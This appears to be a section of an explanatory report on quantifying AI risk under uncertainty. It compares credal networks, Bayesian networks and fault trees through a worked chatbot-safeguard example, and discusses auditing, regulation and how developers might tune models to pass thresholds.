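When probabilities are given as ranges, the option with the best expected value may depend on which values in those ranges are right. Suppose each harmful answer that reaches a user costs the chatbot company $1,000. The company could buy a tool that rewords answers plainly before the filter and the reviewer see them, which removes the effect of disguise. Alternatively, it could use the tool on only a random half of the answers, or hire a second reviewer who works independently and misses harmful answers at the same rates as the first. The table gives the total cost per million requests, including the cost of the measure.

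| Option | Cost of the measure | Total if 2% are disguised | Total if 30% are disguised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | $0 | $145,000 | $1,125,000 |
| Use the tool on every answer | $525,000 | $600,000 | $600,000 |
| Use the tool on half the answers | $300,000 | $410,000 | $900,000 |
| Hire a second reviewer | $600,000 | $657,500 | $1,305,000 |

Mauá and Cozman describe several rules for such cases. Maximin picks the option with the best worst case, which here is to use the tool on every answer. It always produces a choice, but in this case the choice depends entirely on the upper end of the range. If the company lowered that end from 30% to 14%, the maximin choice would be to change nothing.

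E-admissibility keeps every option that is best for at least one probability in the range. Changing nothing is best if fewer than 15% of requests are disguised, and using the tool on every answer is best above that, so the rule keeps both. Using the tool on half the answers is never best, so the rule excludes it.

Maximality rejects an option only if some other single option is better across the whole range. It keeps the half-measure, which is better than changing nothing when c is high and better than full use of the tool when c is low. One reason to keep it is that it never costs over $300,000 more than the cheapest option, whereas changing nothing could cost $525,000 more and full use of the tool $455,000 more.

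All three rules exclude the second reviewer, because using the tool on every answer is cheaper at every point in the range. The company can therefore drop that option without learning more about disguise. To choose among the others, it has to investigate further or decide how cautious to be.

Engineers don't always apply these rules in the same way. Morais and colleagues looked for the earlier mistake most strongly linked to an error in opening the tank valve, and chose failure to check the tank pressure because it had the highest upper probability. They call this interval dominance, but Mauá and Cozman define interval dominance as rejecting a candidate only if its upper probability is below another candidate's lower one. On the published figures, that definition would have ruled out only one of the six tasks compared. Picking the highest upper probability gives a clear answer, but it favours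 whatever the analysts know least about.

### A distribution over the possible probabilities

The company could instead describe its uncertainty about c with a probability distribution. This is a second-order distribution, because it gives the probabilities of different probabilities. The Analytica model of Carlsmith's argument uses one to represent the spread of reviewers' opinions.

A second-order distribution allows errors to cancel out. In the example where all six of the chatbot's probabilities could be 20% too high or too low, if the errors are independent and every value in each range is equally likely, about 90% of the results fall between 0.0003 and 0.0006. That is much narrower than the credal network's range of 0.00018 to 0.00086. A company can use the mean, 0.000425, to compare the expected costs of its options, and can update the distribution in the usual way when it has more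 test results.

Someone has to choose the distribution's shape, which is difficult when the company knows only that c is between 0.02 and 0.3. It could treat every value in this range as equally likely, or every doubling as equally likely, so that a value between 0.02 and 0.04 is as probable as one between 0.04 and 0.08. Neither choice seems biased, but they give different answers.

| | Every value equally likely | Every doubling equally likely |
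|---|---|---|
| Mean disguised share | 0.16 | 0.103 |
| Probability of the top event | 0.000635 | 0.000437 |
| Chance that c is too high to meet the limit of 0.0005 | 64% | 33% |

On average, the company would exceed its limit with the first distribution and stay within it with the second, although it has learned nothing about disguise. A credal network would include both possibilities.

A single average can also hide conflict. If one expert is sure that c is 0.02 and another that it is 0.3, giving them equal weight produces the same 0.000635 as two experts who both say 0.16. But the first of the disagreeing experts thinks the company is well within its limit, while the second thinks it is at more than twice the limit. Publishing the whole distribution would show this, unless someone had smoothed the two opinions into a curve that peaks in the middle. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential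 Risk* goes further and doubts that any expected value based on an average of such different opinions would be credible. That is a reason to show the spread, although the spread doesn't determine what anyone should do either.

### Several models side by side

Ranges in a probability table don't help much when experts disagree about the graph. If they disagree only about whether to include an arrow, the modeller can include it and set ranges that allow the table's rows to be equal across the parent's states, which would mean the arrow has no effect. Disputes about which variables matter or which way an arrow points usually need separate models. Mauá and Cozman report no consensus on whether a credal network learned from data should have one graph or a set of them.

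Participants in the 2026 workshop on AI risk modelling increasingly favoured several models over a single unified one. Agreement between models can make their results more credible, but Jackson and colleagues also value disagreement, because a large difference between results helps to identify the assumption that caused it. They also say that different questions may need different models, since a model for judging whether a risk has crossed a threshold may not be the best one for comparing safeguards.

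One way to combine such models is Bayesian model averaging, which researchers use in climate science and epidemiology. It weights each model by how well it predicted the data:

P(harm | data) = Σ P(harm | model, data) × P(model | data).

Suppose the company has two models of the chatbot and starts with equal confidence in each. In the first, the safeguards' misses are unrelated, so both miss a harmful answer with probability 0.02. The second includes disguise, which raises this probability to 0.0425. The company then tests 200 harmful answers, and both safeguards miss seven of them. This result is 2.2 times as likely under the second model, so that model's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.69. The averaged probability of the top event is 0.01 × (0.69 × 0.0425 + 0.31 × 0.02) = 0.000355.

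Jackson and colleagues point to weather forecasting, where this kind of averaging has produced well-calibrated forecasts. But forecasters can check their models against new weather every day. For a catastrophe that has never happened, two models may disagree by a factor of 100 and still fit the available data equally well. Their weights then stay where the analysts first set them, and the average is only as reliable as the analysts' judgement. Averaging would also hide the difference between the models, which Jackson and colleagues consider informative, so anyone who reports an average should also report the separate results.

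They suggest that agreement about which measures work best may matter more than agreement about the size of the risk. In the chatbot example, the second reviewer ranks last both in a model with 2% disguised requests and in one with 30%, although the two risk estimates differ by a factor of nearly eight. But the top-ranked option is changing nothing in the 2% model and full use of the tool in the 30% model. Comparing rankings can therefore eliminate poor options without settling the main choice.

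### Ranges in models of AI risk

Jackson and colleagues do not include credal networks among their examples of possible structures for AI risk models. Such a network could directly use the lowest and highest values that SaferAI's experts gave, but a credal version of SaferAI's whole model would probably produce ranges too wide to be useful. If a model multiplies ten quantities, and the highest value of each is three times the lowest, the highest result is 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, times the lowest.

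A more practical approach would be to use distributions for each expert's own uncertainty and a range for the disagreement between experts. Running SaferAI's simulation separately for each expert, instead of pooling the results, would give each expert's expected loss, and the lowest and highest would form the range. This would require no new questions for the experts, and it would show a regulator whether they all put the risk on the same side of a limit.

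## Can auditors and regulators check a Bayesian network as well as a fault tree?

An auditor can check a Bayesian network about as thoroughly as a fault tree that makes the same assumptions, though it takes longer and there is less official guidance. Most of the extra work comes from modelling dependence, which needs as many numbers in a tree as in a network. Regulators know fault trees well. The US nuclear regulator has studied a network for software but warned against using the results in decisions. Under the new AI rules in the EU and California, developers choose the method.

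### What an auditor does with each diagram

An auditor can read a fault tree aloud as an ordinary sentence. For the chatbot, that sentence is "A harmful answer reaches a user if the model produces it, the filter misses it and the reviewer misses it." An engineer who knows the product can judge whether this is true without knowing any probability theory. Barrett and Baum describe the containment gate in ASI-PATH in two incompatible ways, and reading the tree aloud would have caught the inconsistency.

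The auditor can then list the minimal cut sets. The version of the chatbot's tree that includes disguised requests has four, each combining a harmful answer from the model with one way past each safeguard. The most probable, at 0.00031, is the one in which disguise defeats both safeguards.

Auditors can also use cut sets to check rules that involve no probabilities. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives "no single failure shall cause loss of life" as an example of a safety goal. A system breaks a rule of this kind if any minimal cut set contains only one event. Portinale and Bobbio's industrial controller would break such a rule because its voter alone can bring down the whole system. Touzet and colleagues found that all five sectors they examined, including nuclear power and aviation, combine fixed requirements of this kind with estimates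 of probability.

A network converted directly from a fault tree has the same cut sets. Once someone edits its tables to include entries such as 0.4, cut sets no longer apply, and the auditor has to decide what probability counts as breaking the rule.

To check the numbers in either diagram, the auditor asks where each one came from. The chatbot's models need the following.

| Model | Probabilities to justify | Probability of the top event |
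|---|---|---|
| Fault tree with unrelated misses | 3 | 0.0002 |
| Network with disguised requests | 6 | 0.000425 |
| Fault tree with disguise as a repeated event | 6 | 0.000425 |

The number of probabilities doubles because of the dependence, whichever diagram the analyst uses.

Checking a network does involve some extra work. The word "AND" fixes how a gate behaves in a fault tree, but a network represents the same gate as a table of eight rows, and someone could have typed 0.9 instead of 1. Software can compare each table with the gate it is supposed to represent, but only if the modeller has recorded which tables are meant to be gates. The other tables can hold any probabilities, so the auditor has to question each row or the rule used to fill them in.

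The auditor also has to ask about the missing arrows. The chatbot's network has five nodes, which form ten pairs. Five pairs have arrows, and there should be a reason for leaving out the arrow in each of the other five.

| Pair without an arrow | What the modeller has to defend |
|---|---|
| Model and filter | The filter's number already describes only harmful answers |
| Model and reviewer | The same is true of the reviewer's number |
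| Filter and reviewer | Disguise is the only reason they miss the same answers |
| Disguise and harm | Disguise causes harm only by defeating the safeguards |
| Disguise and model | Disguise doesn't make the model more likely to produce a harmful answer |

The last claim looks the weakest, since people often disguise requests that the model would otherwise refuse. In the earlier example, this could raise the probability of the top event from 0.000425 to about 0.002.

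### Does a network make hidden assumptions visible?

Supporters argue that Bayesian networks are easier to check because the graph shows what depends on what. Jackson and colleagues call this structural transparency in their paper on cyber thresholds. They argue that people can trace a risk estimate back to its causes instead of having to trust an opaque calculation, and that the diagram gives different groups a common language.

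The chatbot example gives this claim some support. The fault tree with disguise as a repeated event has six basic events, which form 15 pairs, and the usual calculation treats every pair as independent. Its auditor has more independence assumptions to question than the network's auditor, and the diagram doesn't highlight them. Seeing the network's arrows may at least prompt an auditor to ask why others are absent, but the network doesn't mark the missing arrows either. A network of 30 nodes has 435 pairs, and a reader looking at 60 arrows is unlikely to think about the other 375 pairs without a list. Modellers could supply that list with reasons, grouping pairs that share the same reason.

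The graph also shows only part of the model, so a reader can understand the arrows at a glance without knowing whether the probabilities behind them are reasonable. Fenton, Littlewood and colleagues praise the method's "easily assimilated visual form" in *Bayesian Belief Network Model for the Safety Assessment of Nuclear Computer-based Systems*. Several of the same researchers then had to fill in a large probability table for the quality of the design process. They report in *Examination of Bayesian Belief Network for Safety Assessment of Nuclear Computer-based Systems* (Littlewood, Strigini and colleagues, 1998) that the need for such tables raises difficult questions.

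Experiments are needed to show whether auditors find more mistakes in one kind of diagram than the other, and Jackson and colleagues report no test with readers. Mistakes have been published in both forms, including the contradictory gate in ASI-PATH and the implausible 0.4% in the paper on the RADYBAN conversion program. A fair trial would show two groups of auditors the same system, one group as a tree and the other as a network, with the same errors planted in each. The errors should include a wrong gate, an altered probability and a missing common cause, because some of these are probably easier to spot in a tree and others in a network.

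### The network that the US nuclear regulator studied

The clearest example of a regulator examining a large network is the NRC's *Developing a Bayesian Belief Network Model for Quantifying the Probability of Software* (2018). Protection software, which shuts down a reactor when conditions become dangerous, is a useful comparison for AI because it fails too rarely for engineers to estimate its reliability simply by counting failures.

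The network models the software's development in five phases, from writing the requirements to installation. In each phase, developers introduce some defects and checkers find some, and both numbers depend on the quality of the work. The network multiplies the number of defects left at the end by a fixed factor to get the probability that the software fails when needed. The team worked out this factor from worldwide operating experience and an assumed program size. If the factor is ten times too low, every failure probability the network produces is also ten times too low, however carefully the experts estimated the other inputs.

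The team made some choices that help an auditor. For the requirements phase, 12 attributes, such as hazard analysis and configuration management, indicate the quality of development. Each is graded low, medium or high. The team drew the arrows from quality to the attributes, so each attribute has a table of three rows, or 36 rows in total. Arrows in the other direction would have required a table of 3¹² = 531,441 rows for the quality node. The attributes also come with checklists based on an engineering standard. "Medium" means the developers carried out the required activities well enough for a US licensing review, so a second assessor can check the grade against the same documents.

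The network treats the 12 attributes as unrelated once the overall quality is known. But one tired team might have done both the hazard analysis and the risk analysis, so the two could share weaknesses. The NRC study acknowledges that it did not fully justify the attributes' independence or show that the list was complete.

Experts had to supply most of the numbers, and they disagreed widely. The team split the experts' answers about leftover defects into a high group and a low group.

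| Phase | Chance of finding a defect from an earlier phase, high group | Low group |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| Implementation | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Test | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| Installation and checkout | 0.81 | 0.38 |

As a rough illustration, suppose 100 defects entered the design phase and nobody added any more. Multiplying the chances of missing them would leave 0.2 defects at the end using the high group's figures and about 11 using the low group's, more than 50 times as many. An auditor who saw only the combined distribution might not realise that the two groups disagreed so much.

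The team also tested leaving out the two most unusual opinions on several questions. The expected number of remaining defects fell from 6.02 to 4.32 in the network for an American test reactor's control system, and from 9.89 to 7.53 for a South Korean prototype. Since the model makes failure probability proportional to defects, the first change reduces the estimated risk by 28%.

The study was meant to test whether the method was feasible. It states that "the use of these results to support regulatory decision-making is inappropriate", because the team had limited data and incomplete knowledge of the two systems. It also reports that people are sceptical of expert judgement about safety software, partly because they doubt the chosen experts. Research has continued since, and Idaho National Laboratory has a tool called BAHAMAS that uses a Bayesian network to trace software failures to human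 errors during development, without relying on test data.

### What standards and laws permit or require

Fault trees have an international standard, *Fault tree analysis (FTA)* (2006), from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes standards for electrical and electronic technology. The standard explains the symbols, the mathematics and the steps of an analysis, and IEC guidance also covers how to identify the assumptions behind a tree. An auditor can therefore compare a company's tree with a published description of good practice. A draft of a new edition, CENELEC's *Fault tree analysis (FTA)* (2023), would have extended the guidance to trees that change over time, but the IEC appears to have abandoned that project, so the 2006 edition remains current.

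IEC 31010:2019, a more general standard, lists Bayesian networks among many techniques for assessing risk. Ziosi and colleagues describe it as guidance on choosing a technique. A company can cite it to show that networks are an accepted option, but not to show that a particular network is any good. Standards written for AI don't provide a way to judge that either, because most predate general-purpose systems and deal with AI built for one narrow task.

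In American nuclear regulation, it matters whether the regulator permits a method, studies it or requires it. Existing reactor risk assessments use fault trees and event trees, and since 1995 the NRC has encouraged such assessments where the methods and data are good enough. But when the software study appeared, the NRC still licensed digital systems using fixed engineering criteria. The study did not change that, because reports in its series are not legally binding.

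The EU's Code of Practice doesn't name a method, so a regulator has little basis for rejecting an analysis just because it uses a fault tree or a Bayesian network. The regulator can still ask a company to justify treating two safeguards as independent.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk and to publish risk assessments. Jackson and colleagues summarise the law as covering events that could cause more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Their earlier paper on cyber thresholds describes the law's thresholds as measurable and as automatically triggering action, but that description is less safe to rely on, because a duty to define a threshold doesn't necessarily require a numerical one. Jackson and colleagues say that both the Californian and the European rules largely leave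 the method of assessment open.

| Rule or standard | Fault trees | Bayesian networks |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61025 (the fault tree standard) | Detailed guidance | Not its subject |
| IEC 31010:2019 | Listed as an option | Listed as an option |
| US nuclear regulation | In use for reactor risk assessments | Studied for software |
| EU Code of Practice | Permitted | Permitted |
| California's SB 53 | Not prescribed | Not prescribed |

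None of these rules requires a company to use a Bayesian network. Touzet and colleagues suggest that regulators could require risk models that account for dependence. Such a rule would address the actual weakness of most current models, and a fault tree with repeated events could satisfy it as well as a network could.

### Checks that don't need a catastrophe

Engineers usually test a risk model by comparing its predictions with what happened, as insurers do with flood records. Nobody can do this for a catastrophe that has never occurred. Participants in the workshop behind Jackson and colleagues' paper did not agree on what should replace this comparison, but they suggested several partial checks.

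Sensitivity analysis shows which numbers deserve the most attention. The table gives the effect of raising each of the chatbot's six probabilities by a fifth, one at a time.

| Probability raised by a fifth | Harmful answers reaching users per million requests |
|---|---|
| None | 425 |
| Model produces a harmful answer | 510 |
| Filter misses a disguised answer | 497 |
| Reviewer misses a disguised answer | 497 |
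| Request is disguised | 495 |
| Filter misses an ordinary answer | 439 |
| Reviewer misses an ordinary answer | 439 |

An auditor with limited time should start with the first four probabilities. The last two matter little only because disguised requests cause most of the harm. If 2% of requests were disguised instead of 10%, ordinary misses would cause about half of the harm. The analysis also tests only the numbers in the model. Adding the missing arrow from disguise to the model raised the figure to about 2,000, far more than any change in the table did, and varying the existing numbers one by one would not have revealed that the arrow was missing.

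Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide a change in the result among the inputs that caused it. Suppose an expert expects the share of disguised requests to rise from 10% to 20%, and the model's rate of harmful answers to rise from 1% to 2%. Together these changes would raise the number of harmful answers from 425 to 1,550 per million.

How much each change adds depends on which comes first. Disguise adds 350 if it changes first and 700 if it changes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 525. The model's Shapley value is 600, the average of 425 and 775. The two values add up to the full increase of 1,125. With more inputs, the calculation averages over every possible order.

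An auditor can repeat this with another expert's answers and see whether the ranking holds. If the second expert expects disguised requests to reach 30%, disguise scores 1,050 and the model 775, so the ranking reverses. The company should then be careful about using the ranking to decide what to fix. Jackson and colleagues regard a stable ranking as a sign that the risk model is at least internally coherent. The risk estimate could still be wrong, because if every figure for the AI model's rate of harmful answers were ten times too low, all the Shapley values would also be ten times too low and the ranking would be the same.

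**Tests of single links** provide better evidence because they compare part of the network with observed results. Jackson and colleagues suggest randomised trials, such as ones that measure how much better novice hackers perform with access to an AI model. They recommend comparing the results with the network's estimates before adding them to the network. A probability table that the company has already set from the results will agree with them.

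A test like this can also check whether leaving out an arrow was justified. The chatbot's network implies that among 200 disguised harmful answers, the filter will miss about 110, the reviewer about 130, and both about 72. Suppose the separate counts match these predictions, but both safeguards miss 100 of the same answers. Then the individual probabilities are right, but the network is still wrong because something besides disguise makes the two fail together. The test can be run without any harmful answer reaching a real user. It can't show that the company has thought of every way that harm could happen, so a model that passes may still give only a lower limit on the total risk.

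**A log of assumptions** helps catch estimates that were once reasonable but have gone out of date. It records the evidence behind each number and how confident the modellers are in it. For the chatbot, one entry might record that 10% of requests are disguised, based on a March sample, and that the company must recalculate the risk if a later sample exceeds 12%. At about 12%, the company would break its limit of 500 harmful answers per million. Workshop participants generally wanted updates to follow events such as the release of a much more capable model or the discovery of a new kind of attack, rather than a fixed timetable alone.

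To judge a network as a whole, Jackson and colleagues adapt validity tests that Pitchforth and Mengersen published in 2013. An auditor asks whether the structure matches what is known about attacks, whether specialists find it sensible, whether it omits anything important, whether its results agree with other measures such as red-teaming, and whether it would have predicted recent incidents from earlier data. Agreement with red-teaming is informative only if the modellers did not use the same exercises to fill in the network's tables. Predicting incidents is the hardest test to pass by accident, provided the modellers finalised the network before the incidents happened.

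### Who should do the checking

AI developers have the best information about their systems and a commercial reason to make the risk look small. Some workshop participants therefore wanted developers to build the basic risk models and outside evaluators to challenge those models using independent information. Jackson and colleagues add that an organisation should not audit a developer it has sold services to. One of their research priorities is assigning evaluators at random, which would stop a company from choosing the most lenient one. Touzet and colleagues similarly propose that developers model the risk, independent experts audit the model, and regulators compare the result with limits set in advance.

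Deciding how much the public should see is harder, because an attacker could use a full model of a cyberattack to find the easiest step. Participants supported tiered disclosure, in which the public would see the general findings and trusted technical bodies would see the details. They also thought that a model's structure would often be more useful to share than its numbers, which can be more sensitive and harder to apply elsewhere.

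Publishing only the structure would allow part of an audit. From the chatbot's graph alone, an outsider could see that no arrow runs from disguise to the model, or that the company's programming interface is missing, but could not tell whether the company had understated the number of disguised requests. Someone with access to the probability tables would have to check that, and the public would have to trust that person. Developers may also hesitate to report a danger they have not yet fixed, so participants suggested legal protection for developers who report in good faith.

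The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses work from many independent research groups, is a possible model for combining the results. Participants noted that it works by consensus, which has exposed it to pressure from governments that prefer cautious estimates, and that it has understated how fast the climate would change. AI companies and their governments would have similar reasons to press for low estimates.

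### How a developer could tune a network to pass

A fixed limit gives a developer a reason to adjust the model until the result falls below the limit. Suppose the chatbot company's best estimate is that 13% of requests are disguised. The network then predicts 530 harmful answers per million, over the limit of 500. The company lowers three numbers by 3% each.

| Probability | Best estimate | After adjustment |
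|---|---|---|
| Request is disguised | 13% | 12.6% |
| Filter misses a disguised answer | 55% | 53.4% |
| Reviewer misses a disguised answer | 65% | 63.1% |
| Harmful answers per million requests | 530 | 490 |

The system now passes. Each change is well within the uncertainty of the estimate, so an auditor checking the numbers one at a time would probably accept all three. An analyst can tune a fault tree with the same common cause in the same way. A larger network has more numbers to adjust, so each adjustment can be smaller.

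Choosing which experts to count can have the same effect. The nuclear team openly left out unusual opinions to see how much they mattered, and in one case the expected number of defects fell by more than a quarter. A developer could do the same and present it as routine data cleaning. Leaving out an arrow can also lower an estimate. If the chatbot company ignored disguise altogether, its original estimate would fall from 425 to 200.

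Auditors can make tuning harder by having the company fix the graph, the experts and the rules for combining their answers before anyone calculates the result. The company would record each later change in the log, with the reason and the effect on the estimate, so auditors could see a run of small changes in the same direction. Jackson and colleagues expect thresholds set in advance to require simpler models whose results others can reproduce, and suggest that enforcing a threshold may require cautious assumptions and upper estimates. If a result is close to the limit, such as 490 against a limit of 500, an auditor could ask the company to show that it still passes when the most influential numbers are at the upper end of their plausible ranges.
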